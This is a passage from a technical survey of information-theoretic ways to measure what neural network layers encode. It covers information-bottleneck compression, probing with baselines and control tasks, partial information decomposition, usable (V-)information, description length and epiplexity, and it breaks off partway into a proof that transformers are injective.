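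Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on a task small enough to run every possible input. The input was 12 binary digits, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns and 12 bits of entropy. The label was yes or no, and the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about it. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2, with tanh activations between −1 and 1. The researchers divided that range into 30 equal bins and treated two activation vectors as the same if every unit fell in the same bin in both. They could then calculate the mutual information by counting over all 4,096 inputs.

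I(X;T) can fall because the activations are binned. With exact activations, nearly every input would have its own vector, and the layer would keep all 12 bits. So "compression" here means that inputs which used to land in different bins now land in the same ones.

Training went through two phases. During fitting, which lasted about 350 passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. During compression, which took thousands more passes, they lost information about the input, while information about the label mostly held steady or rose. Compression began when the weight updates stopped pointing in a consistent direction and became mostly noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby think the noise causes the compression, because once the error is small, random changes to the weights can scramble any information the label doesn't depend on.

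They also found that compression was harmful in networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, where it removed information about the label too. Extra layers sped up learning. With six hidden layers, the output had all the available information about the label within 400 passes, while a network with one hidden layer still fell short after 10,000.

If this result held for networks in general, two numbers per layer would describe what training does to any of them. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that they did not know whether it did. On a larger task, recognising handwritten digits, they checked only the change in the weight updates. Later results were mixed. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2018 study found no compression in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, while a 2023 study found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

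### Language models on the information plane

Binning every unit takes far too much memory in a large language model. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, used a cheaper estimate:

1. Scale every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Choose 100 random reference directions. Divide each vector's weight of 1 among them, giving more to the directions it is closer to.
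3. Average these shares over all tokens, which gives a probability distribution over the 100 directions. Calculate its entropy, divide by the maximum possible (log 100) and average over the model's layers.
4. Do the same using only the tokens that share a particular input, such as every occurrence of "parents". The average drop in entropy is the estimate of I(X;T).

For a language model, X is the text up to the current token and Y is the text that follows. Most long passages occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues shortened both to between one and four tokens. They ran the models on 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text.

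They focused on OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. In the version with 7 billion weights, information about the following text rose first. Then, as the model's prediction error began to level off, information about the input fell, and the model moved towards the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), where all the information kept about the input is also information about the following text. The 32-billion version did much the same. The 1-billion version showed the same initial rise but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line.

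So the two larger models fit the two-phase theory, and the smallest fits only half of it. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data this complex. They also looked at Pythia, an older family of models. Its 6.9-billion-parameter model was still in the expansion phase late in training, which they attribute to too little training data. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. If any model that doesn't compress can be called too small or undertrained, the theory becomes hard to refute.

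The common scale is more useful in their comparison of 47 finished models from six families. For each model, they divided I(T;Y) by I(X;T) to get the number of bits about the following text per bit about the input. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, although they calculated it from ordinary web text without any benchmark questions. Information about the following text did not predict scores by itself (0.08), while models with less information about the current token tended to do better (−0.38). A comparison like this would be hard to make by reading features in 47 models.

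A correlation of 0.52 leaves a lot unexplained, and the ratio had almost no correlation with scores on following instructions (0.07). Conklin and colleagues also took pairs of answers, one of which human raters had preferred, and estimated how much the activations revealed about which answer was preferred. This estimate had a correlation of 0.76 with the average benchmark score. But they note that the preferred answers in their data were often also more correct or relevant, so the figure may partly reflect how well a model represents the difference between right and wrong answers.

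They claim that their estimates can be compared with one another, because the data are the same throughout, but not that they measure any model's true information content. Using 50 reference directions instead of 100 changed the values for the 7-billion-parameter model but not the two-phase pattern. The straight line is also a looser limit than the true bottleneck curve, which they could not compute for the larger vocabularies. Because the estimates average over layers, they describe a model as a whole and can't show what any one layer encodes.

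Some studies compress the activations before measuring mutual information. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) replaces blocks of hidden states with entries from a learned codebook and measures the mutual information between the codes. This is meant to remove the many small variations in activation vectors that have nothing to do with planning, and to avoid estimating mutual information between such long vectors, which is difficult.

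### Measuring one property with a probe

The information plane covers only the input and the training target. For other properties, such as a word's part of speech, a probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes of different sizes for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out data.

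Pimentel and colleagues argue that if a probe can predict the labels of new examples from the activations, the activations must contain information about those labels, however complex the probe is. On this view, a powerful probe can learn the task and still reveal what the representation encodes, whereas the usual worry is that it might do only the first.

A figure in bits still needs something to compare it with. BERT's high score on English part-of-speech tags sounds impressive until one considers how much the word alone gives away. "The" is nearly always a determiner, whatever the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues therefore subtract what a simpler representation provides. They define a control function c, which replaces BERT's vector for a word in context with a fixed vector for that word, and call the difference the gain:

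gain = I(Y;T) − I(Y;c(T)) = H(Y|c(T)) − H(Y|T)

Their main control was fastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. For English tags, the remaining uncertainty was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy of the tags.

They ran the comparison in eleven languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. They also tried a harder property, dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words (for example, that one is the subject of the other). Four of the languages show the range of results:

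| Language | Gain on part of speech | Gain on dependency labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 bits (4.4%) | 0.55 bits (12.2%) |
| Korean | 0.27 bits (8.8%) | 0.36 bits (8.7%) |
| Czech | 0.02 bits (0.5%) | 0.17 bits (4.1%) |
| Turkish | −0.13 bits (−4.2%) | 0.05 bits (1.2%) |

On part of speech, BERT outperformed the control in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% in each. On dependency labels, it did so in all eleven, but by at most about 12%, in English. BERT dates from 2018, so these results are weak evidence about current models. Baselines are still useful, because a layer can hold nearly all the information about a property even when most of that information comes from the identity of the word.

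The negative gains come from estimation error. The true gain can't be negative, because the control is computed from BERT's own vector and so can't contain more information than that vector. But the estimated gain is the difference between two cross-entropies, each with its own error. It is too low if the BERT probe falls further short of its ideal than the fastText probe does, and too high in the reverse case. The estimated gain is therefore not a lower bound on the true gain, even though each of the two information estimates is a lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues also accept that, with perfect probes, the gain would describe the language and not BERT, since BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly the same information as the sentence.

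### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information for a whole layer doesn't show how the layer divides that information among its units. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced, splits the total. For two units t₁ and t₂ and a label y, there are three kinds of information about y:

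- unique information, which only one of the units provides
- redundant information, which either unit provides by itself
- synergistic information, which is available only from both units together

These have to add up to the ordinary mutual information:

I(y;t₁,t₂) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic

I(y;t₁) = unique₁ + redundant

I(y;t₂) = unique₂ + redundant

In layer A, neither unit has any information about y by itself, so both of the lower equations equal zero. None of the terms can be negative, which means that the unique and redundant terms are all zero and the whole bit is synergistic. Williams and Beer use XOR as their own example of synergy. In layer B, the second unit is y and the first has no information about it, so the bit is unique to the second unit. For the coin flip b, the two layers swap places:

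| Information (bits) | Unique to unit 1 | Unique to unit 2 | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A, about y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer B, about y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer A, about b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer B, about b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Decomposing the information improves on a total that gives both layers the same score, and the answer is still in bits. But it loses the invariance that made mutual information attractive. Turning layer A into layer B does not change the total, but it completely changes the split. Like reading activations, a decomposition depends on which parts one takes as the sources. In a residual stream, a split between coordinates would be as arbitrary as the coordinates themselves.

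All three kinds can occur together. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies the method to the written steps of a model's reasoning. It gives an example with four independent coin flips (z₁, z₂, z₃ and n). One source holds z₁, z₂ and z₃ XOR n, and the other holds z₂ and n. Together they have 3 bits about the three z flips. The bit about z₁ is unique to one source, the bit about z₂ is redundant, and the bit about z₃ is synergistic, because recovering it requires z₃ XOR n from the first source and n from the second.

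Usually the split is less clear, because there are four unknown terms and only three equations, so one term has to be defined separately. For each value of y, Williams and Beer calculate how much each source reveals about it and take the smaller amount. They define redundancy as the average of these amounts. This compares amounts of information without checking that the content is the same. Suppose the target is the whole input (a, b) and the sources are the two units of layer A. Each unit reveals 1 bit, so the definition makes 1 bit redundant and the other synergistic, even though a and b are independent. The definition that Halder and colleagues use gives each unit 1 unique bit, which seems more sensible.

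Researchers have not agreed on one definition. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, strongly support the approach but report that some of the properties people want from a definition are incompatible, so researchers have to choose a definition to suit the problem. The number of terms also grows so quickly with the number of sources that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more. A layer can have thousands of units, so studies of real models have to use pairs or small groups of units, or summary scores.

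### Where synergy appears in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used the pairwise approach in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. Their sources were attention heads, the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention step. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead used experts, alternative blocks that the model switches between from token to token.

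They gave each model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had it generate 100 tokens in reply to each. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers for each head. For every pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the pair's current values hold about its next values. At each of the two times, the information can be unique to the first head, unique to the second, redundant or synergistic, so there are 16 combinations. They counted information as synergy or redundancy only if it was of that type at both times.

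Finally, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged each head's results over all its partners, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were mainly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mainly redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and among the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite. In Pythia-1B, it was missing at the start of training and emerged gradually, so it doesn't come from the transformer design alone. They compare it to a pattern in the human brain, where earlier work found more redundancy in sensory and motor areas and more synergy in the areas between them.

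The consistency across models is impressive, but the measurement differs greatly from the XOR example. It reduces each head's output vector to its length, which discards the direction and most of what the head might represent. It leaves out the MLP steps and, as Riedl and Rosas point out, detects synergy only between pairs. The ranks show which heads are more synergistic than others in the same model, but not how many bits of synergy there are. Most importantly, the target is the heads' own future activity rather than a label or any property of the text, so a middle layer can be synergistic in this sense without storing anything the way layer A stores y. The study also found that removing the most synergistic heads changed the models' output more than removing heads at random, but this is evidence about what the models use, not about what their layers encode.

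## The case for measuring usable information

Mutual information includes everything that a reader with unlimited computing power could extract, but no part of a network has that much. The layer that receives a vector can multiply it by a matrix, apply a simple function and pass on the result. If a layer stores a property in a form that the remaining layers can't decode, the network can't use that property to produce its output. Researchers also have limited probes and data. These limits are a reason to count only the information that a reader with stated limits can extract.

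*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of what goes wrong when we measure mutual information instead of usable information. Suppose we number every possible sentence and represent each sentence by its number. The number identifies the sentence, so it has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do. But it is almost useless for predicting whether the third word is a verb.

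### Putting limits on the reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits into the definition of entropy. One first chooses a predictive family V, a set of predictors such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. Each predictor f takes a vector t and gives a probability f[t](y) to every label y. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve:

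H_V(Y|T) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[t](y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, which the family may approach without reaching.) Predictors in the family must be able to ignore their input, as a linear classifier does when its weights are zero. This condition guarantees that V-information is never negative.

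When V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. In linear regression, where Y is numerical and the readers make linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian spread, V-information equals the variance of Y times R², the fraction of that variance explained.

Researchers could already estimate V-information by subtracting a probe's cross-entropy from H(Y). This difference is only a lower bound on mutual information, but it directly estimates V-information for the probe's family, provided training has found a probe close to the best in that family.

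In the XOR example, a linear reader gets these amounts:

| Usable information (bits) | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| about a | 1 | 1 |
| about b | 1 | 0 |
| about y | 0 | 1 |

For y, a linear probe gave these same figures as lower bounds on mutual information, but here they are the usable information itself, so the layers no longer have equal values. The table also shows that turning layer A into layer B makes b harder to extract. With a small hidden layer in the probe, all six cells would be 1 bit.

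### Creating usable information

Usable information about y rises from 0 bits at layer A to 1 bit at layer B. The data-processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information, but Xu and colleagues regard it as an advantage of their definition.

Their main example is encryption. Someone intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages and knows the public key. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt the messages, so they have as much mutual information with the opponent's plans as the plain text does. But they contain almost no usable information for a reader with realistic computing power. Decrypting them adds no mutual information but creates a lot of usable information.

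On this view, a network's layers transform the raw input in a similar way. This explains why Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall at deeper layers of image classifiers.

Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. For example, cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. A fast reader could predict such a function's output from its input, but not its input from its output.

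Xu and colleagues tried the measure on short videos of moving digits. In one version the motion is deterministic, so mutual information is the same for every pair of frames and can't reveal their order. With an image-predicting network as the reader, they could use usable information to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. At longer distances the estimates were more erratic, because the network tended to overfit.

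### Estimating it from a sample

Limiting the reader also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N examples differs from the true V-information by at most

4·R_N + 2B·√(2·log(1/δ) / N)

R_N is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit pure noise in a sample of size N. For typical families, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. Richer families have a larger R_N and need more data.

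Estimating mutual information for long vectors is much less reliable. One popular estimator can't return more than the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, and the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

The guarantee covers only sampling error. It assumes that the researcher has found the predictor in the family that best fits the sample. This is reasonable for linear probes, whose training has no suboptimal local minima, but not for deep probes.

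### Control tasks

Rademacher complexity is a theoretical measure of how well a reader can fit noise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already proposed a practical test with a similar purpose. They worried that a probe could score well by learning the task itself, even if the representation did little to help.

They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 gives each word a fixed vector, and layers 1 and 2 take the rest of the sentence into account. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always count as a plural noun. The grammar of a sentence doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

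Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo layer 1 | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points but made the probe far better at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer helped more reliably than dropout, the most common way of restraining probes, which randomly switches off units during training.

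The probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often tagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural names, while the linear probe usually got them right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate signs that such a word was plural and that it was part of a name. If so, the probe computed part of its answer itself instead of reading it all from ELMo's representations.

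Simple probes can miss information too. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0%, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to layer 1 being closer to the original word vectors. Layer 1 may simply make words easier to recognise, which helps a probe guess their tags.

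Researchers still use control tasks, although ELMo is long out of date. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, one task shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

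*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the original method's assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. In that study, a probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one. This made it seem the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite.

That assumption is false for total information. If a layer's vector identifies the word, it also determines the word's random tag, so the layer has full mutual information with the control labels. The real and random tasks differ in how hard it is to compute the label from the vector, and accuracy doesn't measure that difficulty directly.

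### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how much work it takes to extract labels from a layer's vectors. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

If they already shared a trained probe p, the labels would cost

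−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|tᵢ)

bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy added up over the dataset. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the full cost includes getting it to him:

description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels given the probe

A property that follows a simple rule takes fewer bits to send than one that a probe can predict equally well only by memorising thousands of separate cases. Voita and Titov estimate the total number of bits in two ways.

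With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. She and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights, and she then sends a distribution β in place of exact values:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over θ drawn from β of Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|tᵢ)

Training the probe means choosing β to minimise this sum. Weights whose exact values hardly matter can stay close to the prior, so they add very little to it. The version that Voita and Titov use also removes unnecessary units from the probe.

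With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and its training procedure. The transmission then goes like this:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both of them train the same probe on those labels.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block of labels.
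4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their vectors)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples makes all the later blocks cheap.

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's ELMo tasks and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second:

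| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. This makes sense because layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every context, which is all a probe needs to predict the random tags, while some real tags depend on the rest of the sentence. But the random tags have a longer description length, 267 kbits compared with 163 for the real ones, because the probe has to store an arbitrary tag for each word. The variational probe at layer 0 also needed more units for the random tags. After pruning, its hidden layers had 214 and 137 units for the random tags and 33 and 49 for the real ones.

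Sending all the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kbits. A probe on layer 1 compresses them roughly 60-fold, even counting the bits needed for the probe itself.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of ten probe designs, but description length was shorter on the real task for all ten. On the real task, whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

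Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. On a second set of part-of-speech data, probes on layer 1 scored 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, a small gap given that the random model had learned nothing above the word vectors. The variational codes differed more, at 209 kbits for the trained model and 273 for the random one. The trained model had shorter variational codes on all seven tasks, with one exception. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the code for layer 2 was 57 kbits for the trained model and 54 for the random one. The online code reversed that result (55 against 65), so the two codes don't always agree.

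V-information depends only on the best reader in the family, however much data it takes to find that reader, while description length also grows with the amount of data needed or the complexity of the reader's weights. In the XOR example, readers with a small hidden layer get 1 bit about y from either layer, so both layers have the same V-information for that family. The description would normally still be shorter for layer B, where the reader only has to copy the second unit.

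The layer's mutual information with the label is an upper limit on both, so Alice can't save more bits per label than that on average.

### Usable information beyond a baseline

For part of speech, ELMo's layer 2 is better by selectivity, but layer 1 is better by description length. Hewitt and Liang had suggested that word identity was distorting the comparison, and Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing to remove its effect.

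Subtracting the score of a baseline B, such as the layer 0 vectors, can give a negative score to a layer that holds information the baseline lacks. This would happen if the layer encoded only the tags that the word itself doesn't determine. Most words are unambiguous, so the baseline would score much higher than the layer. The gain that Pimentel and colleagues measured for BERT has the same drawback.

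Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

I_V(T → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,T)

One probe takes the baseline joined to the layer's vector as input, and the other takes the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their performance measures what the layer adds to the baseline, so the layer's score doesn't drop if it lacks information the baseline already provides.

With linear probes and 17 coarse part-of-speech tags, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. This halved layer 1's lead, so word identity explains only part of it.

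The change was more striking in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word vectors. Measured by simple subtraction, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that most of this decline was in information the word vectors already provided, while information from context persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

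### Simple or powerful probes

Every measure so far depends on the choice of probe, and researchers have argued for years about how powerful the probe should be. Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy shows that a representation encodes a property or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy in 2020 because the two do not differ in terms of mutual information.

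Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction. Like Pimentel and colleagues, they split a probe's cross-entropy into H(Y|T) and a KL term. They argued that a low loss can come either from high mutual information, which makes H(Y|T) small, or from a probe that has learned the task, which makes the KL term small. But the KL term is never negative, so a low loss on new examples always requires high mutual information. Even a perfect probe would have a loss of H(Y) on a layer that contains no information about Y. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right that a probe's success on new examples shows that the layer contains the information.

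The distinction is more useful for comparing layers. If two layers have the same mutual information with a label, any difference in a probe's loss must come from the KL term, which reflects how well each layer suits that kind of probe. Someone who only wants the mutual information will treat that difference as error, but it is what someone studying usable information wants to measure.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity and the gain over a baseline are nearly equivalent ways of choosing a probe. When both are measured by cross-entropy, their errors have almost the same formula. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion, using English, French and Spanish text, and reported close agreement, but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. They pointed out that the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion are similar, but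 this similarity could equally mean that none of these rankings is very dependable.

Both sides accept that BERT's vectors for a sentence can't contain more information than the sentence does. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that probing was well founded, and said the field needed a more formal definition of ease of extraction. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that estimating mutual information was the wrong goal. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. If linear readers do well, the property is stored linearly.

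The dispute looks largely settled to the extent that it was about two different quantities, total and usable information. But the theory of usable information still doesn't determine which limits to choose.

### Matching the reader to the network

One answer is to take the limits from the network itself. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have exactly the same design as the component that reads the representation. The probe then measures how much information that component could extract, which is an upper limit on how much it does extract.

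In the XOR example, the right reader depends on which component comes next. Layer A provides 0 usable bits about y if it feeds straight into a linear output, but 1 bit if it feeds into an MLP with a hidden layer. The older advice to use linear probes is a special case of this rule, where the next component is the network's final linear step.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to transformers' attention heads. A head gives each pair of words i and j a weight:

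w(i,j) = softmax over j of (K·rᵢ)·(Q·rⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the vector for word i, and K and Q are learned matrices. The probe is a new head with the same design, trained to recover the sentence's grammatical tree, which shows which word depends on which. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

They estimated that an average English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. From the best layer of each model, the probe extracted:

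| Model | Usable information | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 25.5 bits | 82% |

The probe extracted far less from an untrained model. A more restricted probe with K equal to Q, similar to earlier probes for grammar, extracted only 23 bits, so the earlier probes probably underestimated how much information attention could use.

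The researchers found that none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that closely resembled a grammatical tree. Each head may use part of the tree, or the heads may not use most of this information. A probe with the same design as a component shows only what that component could learn to read, because the probe can learn different weights.

Some methods try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a representation by training against an adversary, a network that tries to predict the attribute. Xu and colleagues found that, on three standard datasets, these methods worked against the kind of adversary used in training, but other kinds could still extract the attribute. A representation with no usable information for one reader may still have some for another, so choosing the wrong reader can make an attribute seem to have been removed when it can still be extracted.

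### Epiplexity

V-information counts the bits that a reader gains about a label. It doesn't show how complicated the reader had to be. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a paper from January 2026, separate the two for a reader with a limited running time T. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that time, they choose the one that minimises

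|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the program's length in bits. If P* is the best program, its length is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|. The remaining cost, H_T(X) = average of log₂(1/P*(X)), is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the structure that a limited reader can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it.

The sum is a description length, like Voita and Titov's, but with an explicit limit on computation. One of the estimates is also closely related to the online code. It adds up, over training, how far the model's loss on each new example is above the final model's loss on that example:

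|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(zᵢ)]

This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is small when a model learns nothing, because the curve stays flat, and also when it learns a trivial rule at once. A long, steady decline gives a large area. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is heuristic. They also offer a more rigorous one, in which a student model learns from a teacher's samples. The two estimates usually rank datasets similarly.

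They illustrate the difference with cellular automata, which update a row of black and white cells by a fixed rule. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates:

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | the model quickly learns a simple pattern |
| 30 | high | low | the model makes no progress |
| 54 | medium | high | the model keeps improving with more computation |

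All three rules are deterministic, so a reader with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about the answers. To a reader with limited computing power, rule 30 looks like noise, but rule 54 has structure worth learning.

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity mainly as a guide to choosing training data, and their experiments are about datasets, not hidden layers. But their definition has a conditional form, S_T(Y|X), which measures the program needed to predict Y from X. If X is a layer's vectors and Y is a label, it would measure how complicated the rule for predicting the label from the layer is. A low value could mean either that the layer makes the label easy to read or that the reader can't find any pattern at all, as with rule 30, so one would have to report the time-bounded entropy too.

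### Comparing whole representations

Measuring usable information doesn't require a label. The target can be another layer's vector, which gives a way to ask whether two layers encode things similarly. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, score how well one representation T₁ predicts another, T₂:

S_V(T₁ → T₂) = 1 − (lowest mean squared error of any map in V) / (variance of T₂)

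This is R², the special case of V-information for numerical targets, scaled to a maximum of 1. They calculate it in both directions and take the lower score, so that one layer doesn't count as equivalent to another just because it contains all of the other's information.

With linear maps (including a constant), layers A and B of the XOR example score 0.5. A linear map from either layer predicts *a* perfectly, but one from layer A can't predict *y* and one from layer B can't predict *b*. If the map has a small hidden layer, the score is 1, so whether the two layers count as half different or identical depends on the kind of map used.

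Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As the definition requires, scores always rose when more flexible maps were allowed, from rotations to rotations with scaling to any linear map plus a constant. In simple fully connected networks, the scores for rotations with scaling closely tracked two similarity measures that researchers already use, centred kernel alignment (R² = 0.94) and representational similarity analysis (0.91), which comes from neuroscience. Neither measure was designed with a reader in mind, but both seem to approximate how much information a reader limited to rotations and scaling could use.

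They also tested stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map, so the reader is the rest of a real network. Stitching nearly always preserved accuracy when the two layers had a similarity score close to 1. It often did so when the score was low too, because two networks can keep the same information about the label while differing in everything else. It also frequently worked in one direction and failed in the other, since a later layer may have discarded information that an earlier one needs. All the networks in these experiments were image classifiers, and none was a transformer.

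## Can total information tell one layer from another?

Layers A and B of the XOR example hold the same total information, so mutual information with the input or with y can't distinguish them. It could distinguish the layers of a real network if some discarded more information than others. But there is a strong argument that, in many networks, no hidden layer discards any information.

If a layer gives every input its own vector, one can in principle work out the input from the vector. No uncertainty about the input remains, so I(X;T) = H(X). For any label Y, the data-processing inequality gives I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X), because the network computes T from X. One can also compute X from T, which gives I(Y;X) ≤ I(Y;T), so I(Y;T) = I(Y;X). Neither H(X) nor I(Y;X) depends on the layer, so all such layers have the same total information about the input and about any label.

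### No more than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues applied this argument to BERT in 2020. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector twice, whether for words in different sentences or for words at different positions in one sentence. BERT then has an inverse, BERT⁻¹, which turns the vectors back into the sentence S, and

I(Y;S) ≥ I(Y;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Y;S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained BERT, as long as its vectors were also unique.

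The assumption is stronger than the theorem needs, since it implies that a single token's vector identifies the whole sentence. If it holds at every layer above the word vectors, a token's vector gains all the information about the sentence at the first attention step, and the amount does not change after that.

Pimentel and colleagues called the assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, and vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would never coincide. This argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because BERT's vectors are not random draws and a network could send every sentence to the same point.

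### A proof for decoder-only transformers

In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar property for decoder-only transformers. This is the type behind most chatbots, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. They start with random weights and train for any finite number of gradient descent steps. With probability 1, any two different prompts then give different vectors at the last token. The proof goes roughly like this:

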